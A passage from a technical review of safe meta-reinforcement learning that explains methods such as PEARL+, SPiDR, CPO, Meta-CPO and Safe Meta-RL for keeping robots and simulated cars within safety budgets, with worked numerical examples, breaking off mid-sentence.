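The margin is necessary because training can cover only a limited number of tasks, and the live task will differ a little from all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour measure the distance between two tasks by the largest difference in their rewards, constraint values, starting positions or transition probabilities. If the live task is within $\varepsilon$ of a simulated one, the policy's margin shrinks by at most

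$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expression in brackets is 190. A difference of 0.001 could therefore reduce the margin by 0.19, where each step's constraint value is between −1 and 1.

#### When the tasks agree about caution

The condition is easy to meet when one task is the most dangerous whatever the agent does. Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall, on a floor whose friction coefficient is somewhere between 0.6 and 1.0. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If it brakes from 4 metres a second, it stops in 1.4 metres on the most slippery floor and in less on any other. This policy is safe with at least 0.6 metres to spare, even though the exact friction coefficient is unknown.

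Ni and Kamgarpour rely on the same pattern in their experiment. An agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid containing hazards, and the tasks differ only in how often the agent moves in a random direction instead of the intended one. A policy that stays within budget in the noisiest grid also does so in the others, so they get a shared starting policy by solving only the noisiest grid. This policy takes a longer route around the edge.

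#### When the tasks disagree

Now suppose a car must immediately choose a side of the road, and the correct side is left on some roads and right on others. Choosing the wrong side has a cost of 1. If the policy chooses left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $1-p$ on roads where left is correct and $p$ on roads where right is correct. These costs add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. With a budget of 0.2, no policy is feasible on both kinds of road, although each kind has a perfectly safe policy.

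Simulated training cannot remove this conflict. Xu and Zhu train on whichever task the current policy violates most, but the best this could produce here is a policy that picks a side by coin toss. With a budget of 0.6, that policy would satisfy the simultaneous Slater condition with a margin of 0.1, even though it would choose the wrong side half the time.

A third action, waiting, might resolve the conflict. If the car can wait safely at the kerb, it can see which side other drivers use before choosing. Waiting may not be safe for a car already in traffic. Ni and Kamgarpour define the condition for policies that respond only to the current state, so a policy with memory may be safe in every task even when no policy of that kind is.

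When there is no shared safe policy, meta-training can still help in smaller ways. The designer can discover the conflict in simulation, before any real car moves, and then divide the tasks into groups. For example, the manufacturer could set each car's country at the factory and give it a safe starting policy for that country's side of the road. If the designer cannot separate the tasks, training can still make a bad start less likely. If nine roads in ten require driving on the left, a policy that always chooses left will be wrong less often than one that chooses at random, but it will be wrong every time on the remaining tenth of roads.

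Even a starting policy that is feasible in every task may not be safe from every state. This matters for SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues), which returns control to the starting policy partway through a run, possibly in a state that policy would never have reached on its own.

### Training the policy for its first attempt

*Prior Is All You Need to Improve the Robustness and Safety* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the starting policy to a car's factory settings, which have to be safe in cities and countries with different driving habits. The paper's method, PEARL+, modifies PEARL. A PEARL agent begins a new task by drawing its guess $z$ about the task from a fixed distribution $p_0(z)$, but meta-training improves the policy using values of $z$ inferred from experience in the task. Crashes caused by a random first guess therefore have almost no influence on the policy.

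PEARL+ adds the first attempt to the objective. Leaving out a regularising term that the two methods share, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\big[R(\mathcal{T}, z)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_0(z)}\big[R(\mathcal{T}, z)\big]\Big].$$

Here $R(\mathcal{T}, z)$ is the reward the policy earns in task $\mathcal{T}$ when it acts on $z$, and $q(z \mid c)$ is the distribution inferred from experience $c$. The first term, taken from PEARL, rewards good performance after adaptation. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards good performance when the policy acts on a random guess. PEARL+ also trains a second value network to estimate rewards under random guesses.

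Wen and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. A two-legged walker had to reach different speeds, and a four-legged "ant" had to move at different speeds and in different directions. A car had to merge onto a motorway where traffic moved at 50 to 70 miles an hour, with 30 to 50 vehicles per kilometre. The table shows how often the robots fell or otherwise ended up in an unhealthy pose, and how often the car crashed.

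| Problem | Fine-tuning, first attempt | MAML, first attempt | PEARL, first attempt | PEARL+, first attempt | PEARL, after one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | about 0% | 2.0% | 60.7% | about 0% | 2.9% |
| Ant | 13.3% | 3.3% | 33.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Motorway merge | 14.5% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

Before adapting, PEARL failed more often than the fine-tuning baseline on all three problems. Its failure rate fell sharply after a single run, so comparing only the adapted policies would have missed almost all of the danger. With PEARL+, the car usually accelerated to match the traffic before merging, which shows that going slowly is not safe in every environment.

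The extra safety did not lower the final reward. On the motorway, PEARL+ earned about 70 after adaptation, compared with 67 for PEARL. A version of PEARL+ without the second value network crashed about as rarely as the full method on its first attempt, so the safety gain came mainly from the new objective. However, that version earned only 54 after adaptation.

The 0.04% motorway result is less precise than it looks. In other comparisons in the same paper, PEARL+ had crash rates of 0.9% and 2.5% before adaptation, while PEARL's ranged from 27% to 38%. The improvement is large in every case, but at a rate of 2.5% the agent would still crash in one of every 40 first merges.

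The weight $\alpha$ also has to be chosen carefully. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the car crashed in 35% of its first attempts, almost as often as with PEARL. With $\alpha$ at 5, it hardly ever crashed at first, but it crashed in 11.8% of attempts after adapting. One possible reason is that the policy receives $z$ with no indication of whether it was guessed at random or inferred from evidence. If training puts too much weight on random guesses, the policy may learn to ignore $z$ even when it is informative.

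Wen and colleagues describe PEARL+ as a response to distribution shift, by which they mean the mismatch between the agent's first guess at its task and the actual task. They drew the test tasks from the same ranges as the training tasks, so the results don't show how PEARL+ would handle heavier traffic or an icy road. PEARL+ also has no safety budget and discourages crashes only through large penalties in the reward.

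### Turning disagreement between simulators into a cost

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues developed for their race car, aims to keep unsafe behaviour within a set limit on the first real run. It builds on domain randomisation, a common technique that trains a single policy across simulators with different physics. With a safety limit, domain randomisation maximises average reward while keeping the average amount of unsafe behaviour across simulators within that limit. The policy can meet this limit on average yet exceed it in some simulators, and the simulators may all be wrong in the same direction.

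As and colleagues illustrate this second problem with an agent that chooses between two actions. Either one may lead to a state that gives a reward and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. In one version, the bold action leads there with probability 0.55 in every simulator but 0.60 in reality. For the cautious action, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 4.95, the bold action appears to use the whole budget without exceeding it, so domain randomisation chooses it for its higher reward. Its real cost is 5.4. Weighting the simulators differently wouldn't help, because they all have the same error.

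SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulators' predictions are unreliable. At each step of training, several simulators with different physics start from the same state, take the same action and predict the next state. The variance of their predictions, summed over all the numbers that describe the state, gives the disagreement $v(s,a)$. The method then replaces the ordinary cost with

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

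where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. Any standard solver can then find the policy with the highest average reward that keeps this larger cost within the original budget.

For example, suppose four simulators predict speeds of 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 metres a second after gentle braking, and 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 after hard braking. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 5$, gentle braking adds about 0.01 to the cost, while hard braking adds 1, the same as a step outside the arena. The policy learns to avoid situations that would require hard braking.

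#### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost across the simulators, indexed by $\xi$. In the second term, $D$ measures how far a simulator's prediction $\hat p_\xi$ is from the real dynamics $p^*$, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. If the penalty is at least as large as this error term everywhere, any policy that stays within the budget with the penalty included also stays within it in reality, even without live data.

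Simulation alone is not enough to calculate the right penalty, because $L_C$ and $D$ depend on the real system. As and colleagues show that a suitable multiple of the disagreement, plus correction terms, exceeds the error with high probability. Their proof assumes that reality is close to the average simulator and that the simulators' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. Without that minimum, identical simulators would have no disagreement, however wrong they were. The simulators also share one cost function, so the guarantee does not cover tasks that differ in what counts as a hazard.

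Ni and Kamgarpour name SPiDR as one way to find a policy that is safe in every simulated task. The bound supports this, because each simulator can be treated in turn as the real system. If the tasks conflict too much, as when some require driving on the left and others on the right, no policy will meet the budget once a sufficient penalty is included. The remaining options, according to As and colleagues, are to improve the simulator or to learn safely on the real system.

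#### Results on real robots

As and colleagues ran each policy five times on the race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They counted a Go1 step as unsafe if any joint was in the outermost part of its range, where the legs could collide. SPiDR kept both robots within their safety limits. Plain domain randomisation met the Go1's limit in simulation but not on the real robot, as had happened with the race car. The difference between the two methods on the Go1 remained with another learning algorithm.

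SPiDR's Go1 also completed every trial without falling. A policy trained with RAMU, a competing method designed to withstand unfavourable changes in the dynamics, followed its commands in only 12% of trials. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RAMU, because its policy had trained on a single simulator without varied physics.

The researchers also tried two simpler remedies on the race car. In simulation, they widened the domain randomisation range for throttle strength from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its limit in the test environment. They also trained a policy with a budget of zero, which lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough, partly because the solver could not find a policy that met this budget even in simulation. A tighter budget also requires the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR requires more caution where the simulators' predictions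 differ.

In another simulated test, none of the training simulators modelled the forces between the tyres and the ground, but the test simulator did. SPiDR was the only method that kept the car within its limit. So disagreement between simulators can be a useful warning even when they all leave out the same effect, though this test does not show that it will always work.

The need to tune $\lambda$ on the real robot weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no live data. The SPiDR paper recommends starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial value is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience with the simulator. Each reduction then tests a less cautious policy on the real robot.

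### The reward lost to caution

The penalty can rule out actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and the theory gives no bound on how much reward is lost as a result. In one simulated task, the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart. The simulators' predictions differ most when the pole is nearly upright and the cart is pushing, so the penalty is highest close to the goal.

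The losses were small in most of As and colleagues' experiments. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation because it drove more slowly and so did not overshoot the parking spot. In a simulated pole-balancing task, a single value of $\lambda$ met the limit for every range of motor strengths the researchers tried, with some loss of reward.

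Using one policy for every environment causes a larger loss. When the car is 2 metres from a wall, it can stop in time from about 6.3 metres a second on the floor with the most grip, but from only about 4.9 on the most slippery floor. If it doesn't know which floor it is on, it must stay below 4.9 to be safe on both. On the floor with the most grip, it therefore gives up more than a fifth of its possible speed in every episode until it learns which floor it is on.

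## Changing the policy without exceeding the limits

A car that starts with a policy slow enough for every floor can go faster only by changing that policy, and the guarantee on the starting policy does not apply to the new one. Braking later on a floor with good grip earns more reward but brings the car closer to the wall. An update based only on reward will tend to use up the safety margin and may exceed it.

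The agent also has to estimate costs from a small number of runs. The earlier policy, which enters a hazard at a cost of 10 in 20% of its runs, has an expected cost of 2 without discounting, which is over its budget of 1.5. But if the agent runs it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it has at most one accident and the policy appears feasible. With 100 runs, the chance of this mistake is still about 13%.

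Ideally the agent would evaluate a new policy before running it, but at that point all its data comes from the old policy. For example, a car that brakes later reaches the corner at a higher speed, and its data from slower driving contains little about what happens at that speed.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a method, CPO, that aims to keep a neural-network policy close to its budget at every update. It relies on the cost advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current one is exactly

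$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted.

The agent has no data from $d^{\pi'}$, so CPO substitutes $d^{\pi}$, the states that the current policy visits. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, approximations of this kind have the correct value and slope at the current policy. They become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. Achiam and colleagues bound the error:

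$$J_c(\pi') \le J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

Here $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies over the states that $\pi$ visits, and $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

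With a feasible starting policy and exact estimates, an update that kept the whole right-hand side within the budget $d$ would never exceed it. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the policy might hardly change. CPO therefore drops that term and limits the size of each update instead. From policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

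$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that data collected with the current policy can still predict their behavior reasonably well.

For a network with thousands of parameters $\theta$, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the cost condition with a straight-line approximation:

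$$\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) + b^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0,$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the cost. Suppose there is a single parameter, the policy is 0.5 inside its budget, and the cost rises by 2 per unit of change. The approximation then allows a change of 0.25. If the cost really rises by $2x + 4x^2$ for a change of $x$, a change of 0.25 raises it by 0.75 and takes the policy 0.25 over budget.

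Each CPO update has four steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and estimates its cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. It solves the approximate problem to get a proposed policy.
3. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the approximate cost condition, it makes a recovery update, which lowers cost and ignores reward.
4. It shrinks the proposed change until the estimated conditions hold.

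#### Why the limit holds only approximately

If the agent solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the possible overshoot is about 1.3 when $\gamma = 0.9$ but 140 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound also leaves out errors from the straight-line approximation and from limited data. These errors can produce a policy that violates the constraints, which the recovery update is meant to correct. On a real robot, that update would come after the robot had already run the policy.

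To add a safety factor, Achiam and colleagues increase the cost of each step by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards. In their experiments, this almost completely offset the errors caused by the approximations.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every environment. A Lagrangian method, which gradually adjusts the penalty weight on cost, was less reliable. The ant trained with this method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The cost then rose too fast for the penalty weight to keep up. Fixed penalty weights also worked badly. With a weight of 1, the ant incurred very large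 costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

These results average over 5 or 10 training runs, so a single run could have exceeded the limit more often than the averages suggest. CPO also tends to go right up to the limit, which leaves no margin for an estimate that is slightly too low.

### Meta-training through the constrained update

CPO starts from whatever policy the designer supplies. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, presented at a conference in 2024, use meta-training to choose a starting policy from which a few CPO updates work well. Their method, Meta-CPO, follows the pattern of MAML but replaces its gradient steps with CPO updates:

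1. It samples five simulated tasks.
2. In each task $i$, it begins at the shared parameters $\theta$ and makes five CPO updates, which produce adapted parameters $\phi_i$.
3. It calculates how the average reward and average cost of the adapted policies would change if $\theta$ changed.
4. It makes a CPO update to $\theta$ itself, which raises the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

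The third step is difficult because each $\phi_i$ comes from solving a constrained optimisation problem. Meta-CPO uses differentiable convex programming, which finds how the solution to a convex problem changes when its inputs change. It does this by differentiating a known set of equations that hold at the solution.

In the single-parameter example, a margin of 0.5 allowed a change of 0.25. A margin of 0.6 would allow 0.3, so the derivative of the allowed change with respect to the margin is 0.5. If the trust region were the tighter limit, extra margin would not allow a larger change, and the derivative would be zero. Meta-CPO uses the chain rule to combine such derivatives across the five updates.

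#### Tests outside the training range

Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO on tasks outside the ranges they had used in training. In one environment, a simulated car had to drive in a circle while avoiding walls and hazards. They trained with 3 to 7 hazards, then tested with 7 to 12 hazards and larger circles. They also lowered the cost limit from 10 to 5. Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit, while ordinary CPO and two methods without safety constraints were unstable or failed. Each result comes from three training runs.

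Cho and Sun used small policy networks, with two layers of 32 and 16 units, because the differentiation software could not handle many parameters. They also had to measure the size of an update by the distance between parameters instead of by KL divergence, again because of the software. Equal changes in parameters can have very different effects on behaviour, which they acknowledge can undermine the guarantee of steady improvement. They used several updates per task partly to compensate.

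A more basic problem, which Meta-CPO shares with MAML, is that the training objective covers only the adapted policies, not the starting policy that collects the first live data. Even the adapted policies have to meet the cost limit only on average across tasks. If the starting policy exceeds the limit, CPO can make a recovery update, but only after those first runs. Ni and Kamgarpour point out this gap in live exploration.

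### An update that stays within budget every time

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address both weaknesses. Their method, which Ni and Kamgarpour call Safe Meta-RL, requires the starting policy to be feasible in every task. It also restores a version of the error term that CPO drops. From a starting policy $\pi_\phi$ in task $\tau$, the update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] - \lambda\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

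while satisfying

$$J_c(\pi_\phi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] + \lambda_c\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi) \le d.$$

Here $A_r$ is the reward advantage, defined like the cost advantage. The averages are over the states that $\pi_\phi$ visits and the actions that the new policy $\pi$ would take there. The constants $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$ are large enough to cover the error from using the old policy's states.

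If $\pi_\phi$ is feasible, three results follow:

- **The problem has a solution.** Leaving the policy unchanged makes the advantage and divergence terms zero, so the condition reduces to $J_c(\pi_\phi) \le d$, which already holds.
- **The new policy is feasible.** The left-hand side of the condition is never less than the new policy's true cost.
- **Reward does not fall.** An unchanged policy scores zero on the objective, so the best policy scores at least zero, and the objective never overstates the real improvement.

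The new policy can then serve as the starting point for another update, so every policy in the sequence is feasible.

The penalty here is proportional to the KL divergence, whereas Achiam and colleagues' bound contains its square root. For a small policy change of size $h$, the predicted gain in reward and the square root of the divergence are both roughly proportional to $h$, so a square-root penalty with a large coefficient can rule out every change, however small. The divergence itself is roughly proportional to $h^2$, so a small enough change is still worthwhile if it raises reward and the policy has some margin below the limits.

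#### The closed-form solution

CPO has to approximate its update and then shrink it, but Xu and Zhu's problem has an explicit solution. With one safety constraint, it is

$$\pi^\tau(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right), \qquad \eta = \lambda + (1-\gamma)\,u\,\lambda_c.$$

The number $u \ge 0$ sets how heavily the update penalises cost, like the Lagrange multiplier in earlier methods. The agent calculates it from scratch for each update, so it does not lag behind a sudden change in behaviour. Each constraint has only one such number, however many parameters the policy has.

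For example, suppose a car is equally likely to brake early or late. Late braking has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and early braking has the same values with opposite signs. If we hold $\eta$ at 2 for simplicity and give the cost advantage a weight of zero, the probability of late braking rises from 50% to 73%. With a weight of 1, it rises to only 62%, and with a weight of 3, it falls to 38%.

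The explicit formula also simplifies meta-training. MAML has to differentiate through a gradient step, which involves second derivatives of the loss, collected in a matrix called the Hessian. Xu and Zhu can differentiate their formula directly and avoid the Hessian. Their meta-training solves

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_r^\tau(\pi^\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c^\tau(\pi_\phi) \le d_\tau + \delta_c \;\text{ for every task } \tau.$$

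The reward is an average over tasks, but the constraint applies to each task separately. When the allowance $\delta_c$ is zero, training searches for a starting policy that satisfies the constraint in every task, though such a policy may not exist.

#### Safety or near-optimal reward

Xu and Zhu's main theorem describes a trade-off between safety and reward. It depends on how much the tasks differ, which they measure in two ways. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (2024), they define the variance of a set of tasks as the smallest average squared distance from one policy to the tasks' optimal policies. The safety result uses a separate measure of spread, $R$, because it has to hold for every task. Let

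$$B = \frac{4\gamma\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R,$$

where $A_c^{\max}$ is the largest possible cost advantage and $\alpha$ is a constant. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and $B$, setting the allowance to $\delta_c = B - \epsilon$ gives two guarantees. The adapted policy exceeds its budget by at most $B - \epsilon$ in any task. Its average reward is also close to that of the best policies with budgets of $d_\tau - \epsilon$, with a gap that grows with the variance of the tasks.

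Setting $\epsilon = B$ keeps the adapted policy within its budget, but the theorem then compares its reward only with that of policies that meet a tighter budget. If $\epsilon = 0$, the theorem compares its reward with the true optimum, but the policy may exceed its budget by $B$. The theorem therefore guarantees both strict safety and near-optimal reward only when $B$ is small.

The amount $B$ by which the budget is tightened may not be small. If $\alpha A_c^{\max} R = 0.001$, then $B$ is 0.36 when $\gamma = 0.9$ but about 40 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Tightening a budget of 10 by 40 would make it negative, and no policy could meet a negative budget if costs are never negative. The safety guarantee would still hold if a feasible starting policy existed, but the theorem would give no guarantee about reward.

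#### The experiments

Xu and Zhu tested the method in six simulated environments, three with walking or running robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three with a car or point-shaped robot avoiding unsafe areas. They compared it with Meta-CPO, a version of MAML with a penalty for cost, and Meta-CRPO, a meta-learning method based on CRPO. In Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, they followed up to 15 adaptation steps and recorded the highest cost across all the test tasks. This measure is stricter than the one in Khattar and colleagues' bound, which is an average across tasks.

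The paper reports strict compliance with the safety limits and higher reward than earlier safe meta-learning methods. It also reports up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. These speedups are in computation time and do not reduce the number of live runs the agent needs to estimate its costs.

### When the agent has to estimate its costs

The update formula uses the starting policy's cost and each action's advantages in the live task. An agent could calculate these values if it knew the task's dynamics, rewards and hazards, which is why Xu and Zhu's guarantee depends on the known-task assumption that Ni and Kamgarpour identify. A deployed agent usually has to estimate these values from only a few runs.

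Xu and Zhu's 2024 method, which has no safety constraints, is one way an agent might obtain the estimates. The agent collects one batch of data with the starting policy and estimates the value of each action from what happened afterwards. It then optimises the policy fully on that batch, whereas MAML takes a single gradient step. The agent learns more from each live run this way, but the new policy also depends more heavily on the estimates.

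Suppose the agent underestimates the starting policy's cost by 0.5. An update that appears to bring the cost exactly to the limit could then exceed it by as much as 0.5, even if every other estimate is exact. The next update would start from a policy that exceeds the limit, so the argument that every policy in the sequence is safe would no longer apply.

Estimating advantages is even harder, because the agent needs them for actions that its starting policy rarely takes. If the policy brakes late on 1% of its visits to a state, there is about a 60% chance that 50 visits will include no late braking. A more cautious starting policy produces even less data about the riskier actions that might earn more reward.

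The agent can collect more data before each update. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres and colleagues, analyses an update based on estimated values and gradients and calculates how many episodes are enough for its safety guarantee. The extra episodes do not break the expected-cost limit if the current policy already meets it. But the agent loses reward by running a cautious policy for longer, and each episode still carries whatever risk the limit allows.

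Ni and Kamgarpour also ran Xu and Zhu's method in their grid environment, on ten test tasks where the agent did not know how noisy its movements would be. All the methods started from the same feasible policy and stayed within the safety limit, so the missing guarantee in Xu and Zhu's method caused no visible harm in this experiment. However, the grid had only 49 cells, most of the tasks had similar noise levels, and the published costs are averages over the ten runs.

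### How much experience these methods need

Li and colleagues compared methods on tasks in which the Half-Cheetah robot had to run in different directions or at different speeds without exceeding a speed limit. They left out the methods of Cho and Sun, Xu and Zhu, and Khattar and colleagues because they could not get satisfactory performance from them within their interaction budget. They suggest that poor sample efficiency may be the reason.

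The explanation is plausible because such methods usually need fresh data from the current policy for each update. Li and colleagues also argue that these methods represent uncertainty about the task only indirectly, through the policy's parameters. But they published no results for the three methods, so it is unclear whether the policies earned too little reward or violated the speed limit. If the interaction budget mainly limited simulated training, more simulation might have solved the problem without extra live runs. Xu and Zhu also used Half-Cheetah and reported good results, though under different training conditions.

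Xu and Zhu (2024) accept part of this criticism. They say that methods that update parameters usually perform worse than networks trained to adapt directly from experience, especially when tasks vary widely and data is very scarce. But a general update rule can improve almost any starting policy, even on tasks outside the training distribution, where a network that has learned only to recognise training tasks may fail. This argument concerns reward; in a safety-critical task, the update also needs a feasible starting policy.

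### Masking unsafe actions

A robot that meta-learns from a series of real tasks has no separate simulation phase in which accidents are harmless. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) proposes a method for physical agents in this situation, such as mobile robots. The method applies a mask to the learned policy to reduce the probability of unsafe actions to near zero. For example, if the policy chose an unsafe action 30% of the time, the mask might reduce this to 0.1% and divide the remaining probability among the other actions.

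The mask acts on the policy's choices directly, so it can block a dangerous action even if an update has made that action more likely. The method also learns to choose starting parameters for the next task by solving a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which the current task is the state and the choice of parameters is the action. This helps when tasks follow a pattern, as when a delivery robot usually moves from carpet to tiles.

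The researchers had physical robots in mind but tested the method in four simulated environments: Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. They compared it with other methods, including Khattar and colleagues' Meta-SRL.

If the remaining probability of an unsafe action is only 0.1% at each step, an agent still has a 22% chance of taking at least one in a 250-step episode. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a probability of about 0.004% per step. The agent also has to identify unsafe actions before it can mask them, and in an unfamiliar task it may classify a dangerous action as safe.

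## Choosing among policies learned in simulation

The update methods above compute a new policy from live data, so their safety depends on how well the agent can estimate costs from a few runs. Alternatively, the designer can compute a good policy for each of many simulated tasks and store these policies before deployment. The agent then only has to find out which stored policy suits its task, which can take much less data than learning a policy from scratch.

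Ni and Kamgarpour presented a safe version of this idea at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, building on an earlier method that has no safety limits. Their work is the clearest theoretical account so far of how much simulated training can help an agent that must stay within a safety budget.

### Trying the most promising policy first

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called policy collection-elimination (PCE). In simulation, PCE samples many tasks, finds a near-optimal policy for each, and tests every policy in every task. Some policies work well in several tasks, so PCE can keep a small set of policies that covers nearly all the tasks. It stores each policy with the reward it is expected to earn.

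In the live task, the agent runs the stored policy with the highest predicted reward. If the average reward differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain, the agent discards that policy and tries the one with the next-highest prediction. Suppose three stored policies have predicted rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second is the best policy for the live task, where it earns 0.7 as predicted. The first can earn at most 0.7 there, so the agent eventually discards it and switches to the second, which it keeps without trying the third.

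PCE's regret over $K$ episodes is at most about $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of tasks that together account for nearly all the probability. Without pretraining, a typical bound is $\sqrt{SAHK}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the length of an episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and 20 likely tasks, PCE's bound is about 220 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K}$ on every task distribution.

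They also show a limit on how much pretraining can help in the long run. They construct a set of tasks in which even an agent that knows the exact task distribution eventually has at least a sixteenth of the regret of an agent that knows nothing about it. Prior knowledge is all the agent has in the first episode, but it becomes less useful as the agent learns most of what it needs from the live task over many episodes. This limit matters less for safe exploration, where the early episodes are the main concern.

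PCE is unsuitable for a dangerous environment because it first tries the policy with the highest predicted reward, which is often the riskiest. If a car had one stored policy for each type of floor, PCE would probably start with the one for the floor with the most grip. That policy brakes latest, and the car would try it first even on a wet floor.

### Building the library in simulation

Ni and Kamgarpour keep the library but add a policy that is safe in every task. Their training phase has five steps:

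1. It samples a large number of simulated tasks.
2. It picks the task that has the most other sampled tasks within a distance $\varepsilon$, sets those neighbours aside, and repeats this until few tasks are left over.
3. It checks whether the sample was large enough to trust the result. If not, it doubles the sample and starts again.
4. For each task it picked, it computes a near-optimal policy, which may exceed the safety budget by up to $\varepsilon$.
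5. It computes one safe policy, $\pi_s$, that stays within budget by a margin $\xi$ in all the picked tasks.

The last step assumes that such a policy exists, which is called the simultaneous Slater condition. For each picked task, the library stores the near-optimal policy, along with the reward and safety margin that both policies should have on that task. The second step uses the distance between tasks defined earlier.

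### Mixing a stored policy with the safe one

In deployment, the agent picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward, as in PCE, but at first it runs only the safe policy. It then mixes in the candidate with a weight $\alpha$. At the start of each episode, it runs the candidate for the whole episode with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise runs the safe policy. The expected safety margin of the mixture is therefore

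$$(1-\alpha)\,v_s + \alpha\,v_c,$$

where $v_s$ and $v_c$ are the margins of the safe policy and the candidate. A negative margin means that a policy is over budget.

The agent compares the average reward and cost of its recent episodes with the library's predictions for the current mixture. If either average is too far above or below its prediction, the agent discards the candidate and returns to the safe policy. If both stay close to their predictions for long enough, it raises $\alpha$.

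This check can rule out a candidate before the agent runs it. The library also contains predictions for the safe policy in each candidate's task, and the agent can test those while $\alpha$ is zero. If gentle braking takes longer than predicted for a floor with good grip, that is evidence that the car is on a different floor. The published algorithm collects new data for each candidate, but an agent could probably test the whole library at once with the same safe episodes.

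#### The first weight

Before the agent has run the candidate, it has to allow for the worst. Each step's constraint value is at least −1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the candidate's margin could be as low as −10. Suppose the predicted margin of the safe policy is 1 and the simulation errors are negligible. By the time the agent may raise the weight, its data guarantee with high probability that the safe policy's true margin is at least half the predicted value. The mixture is then sure to stay within budget if

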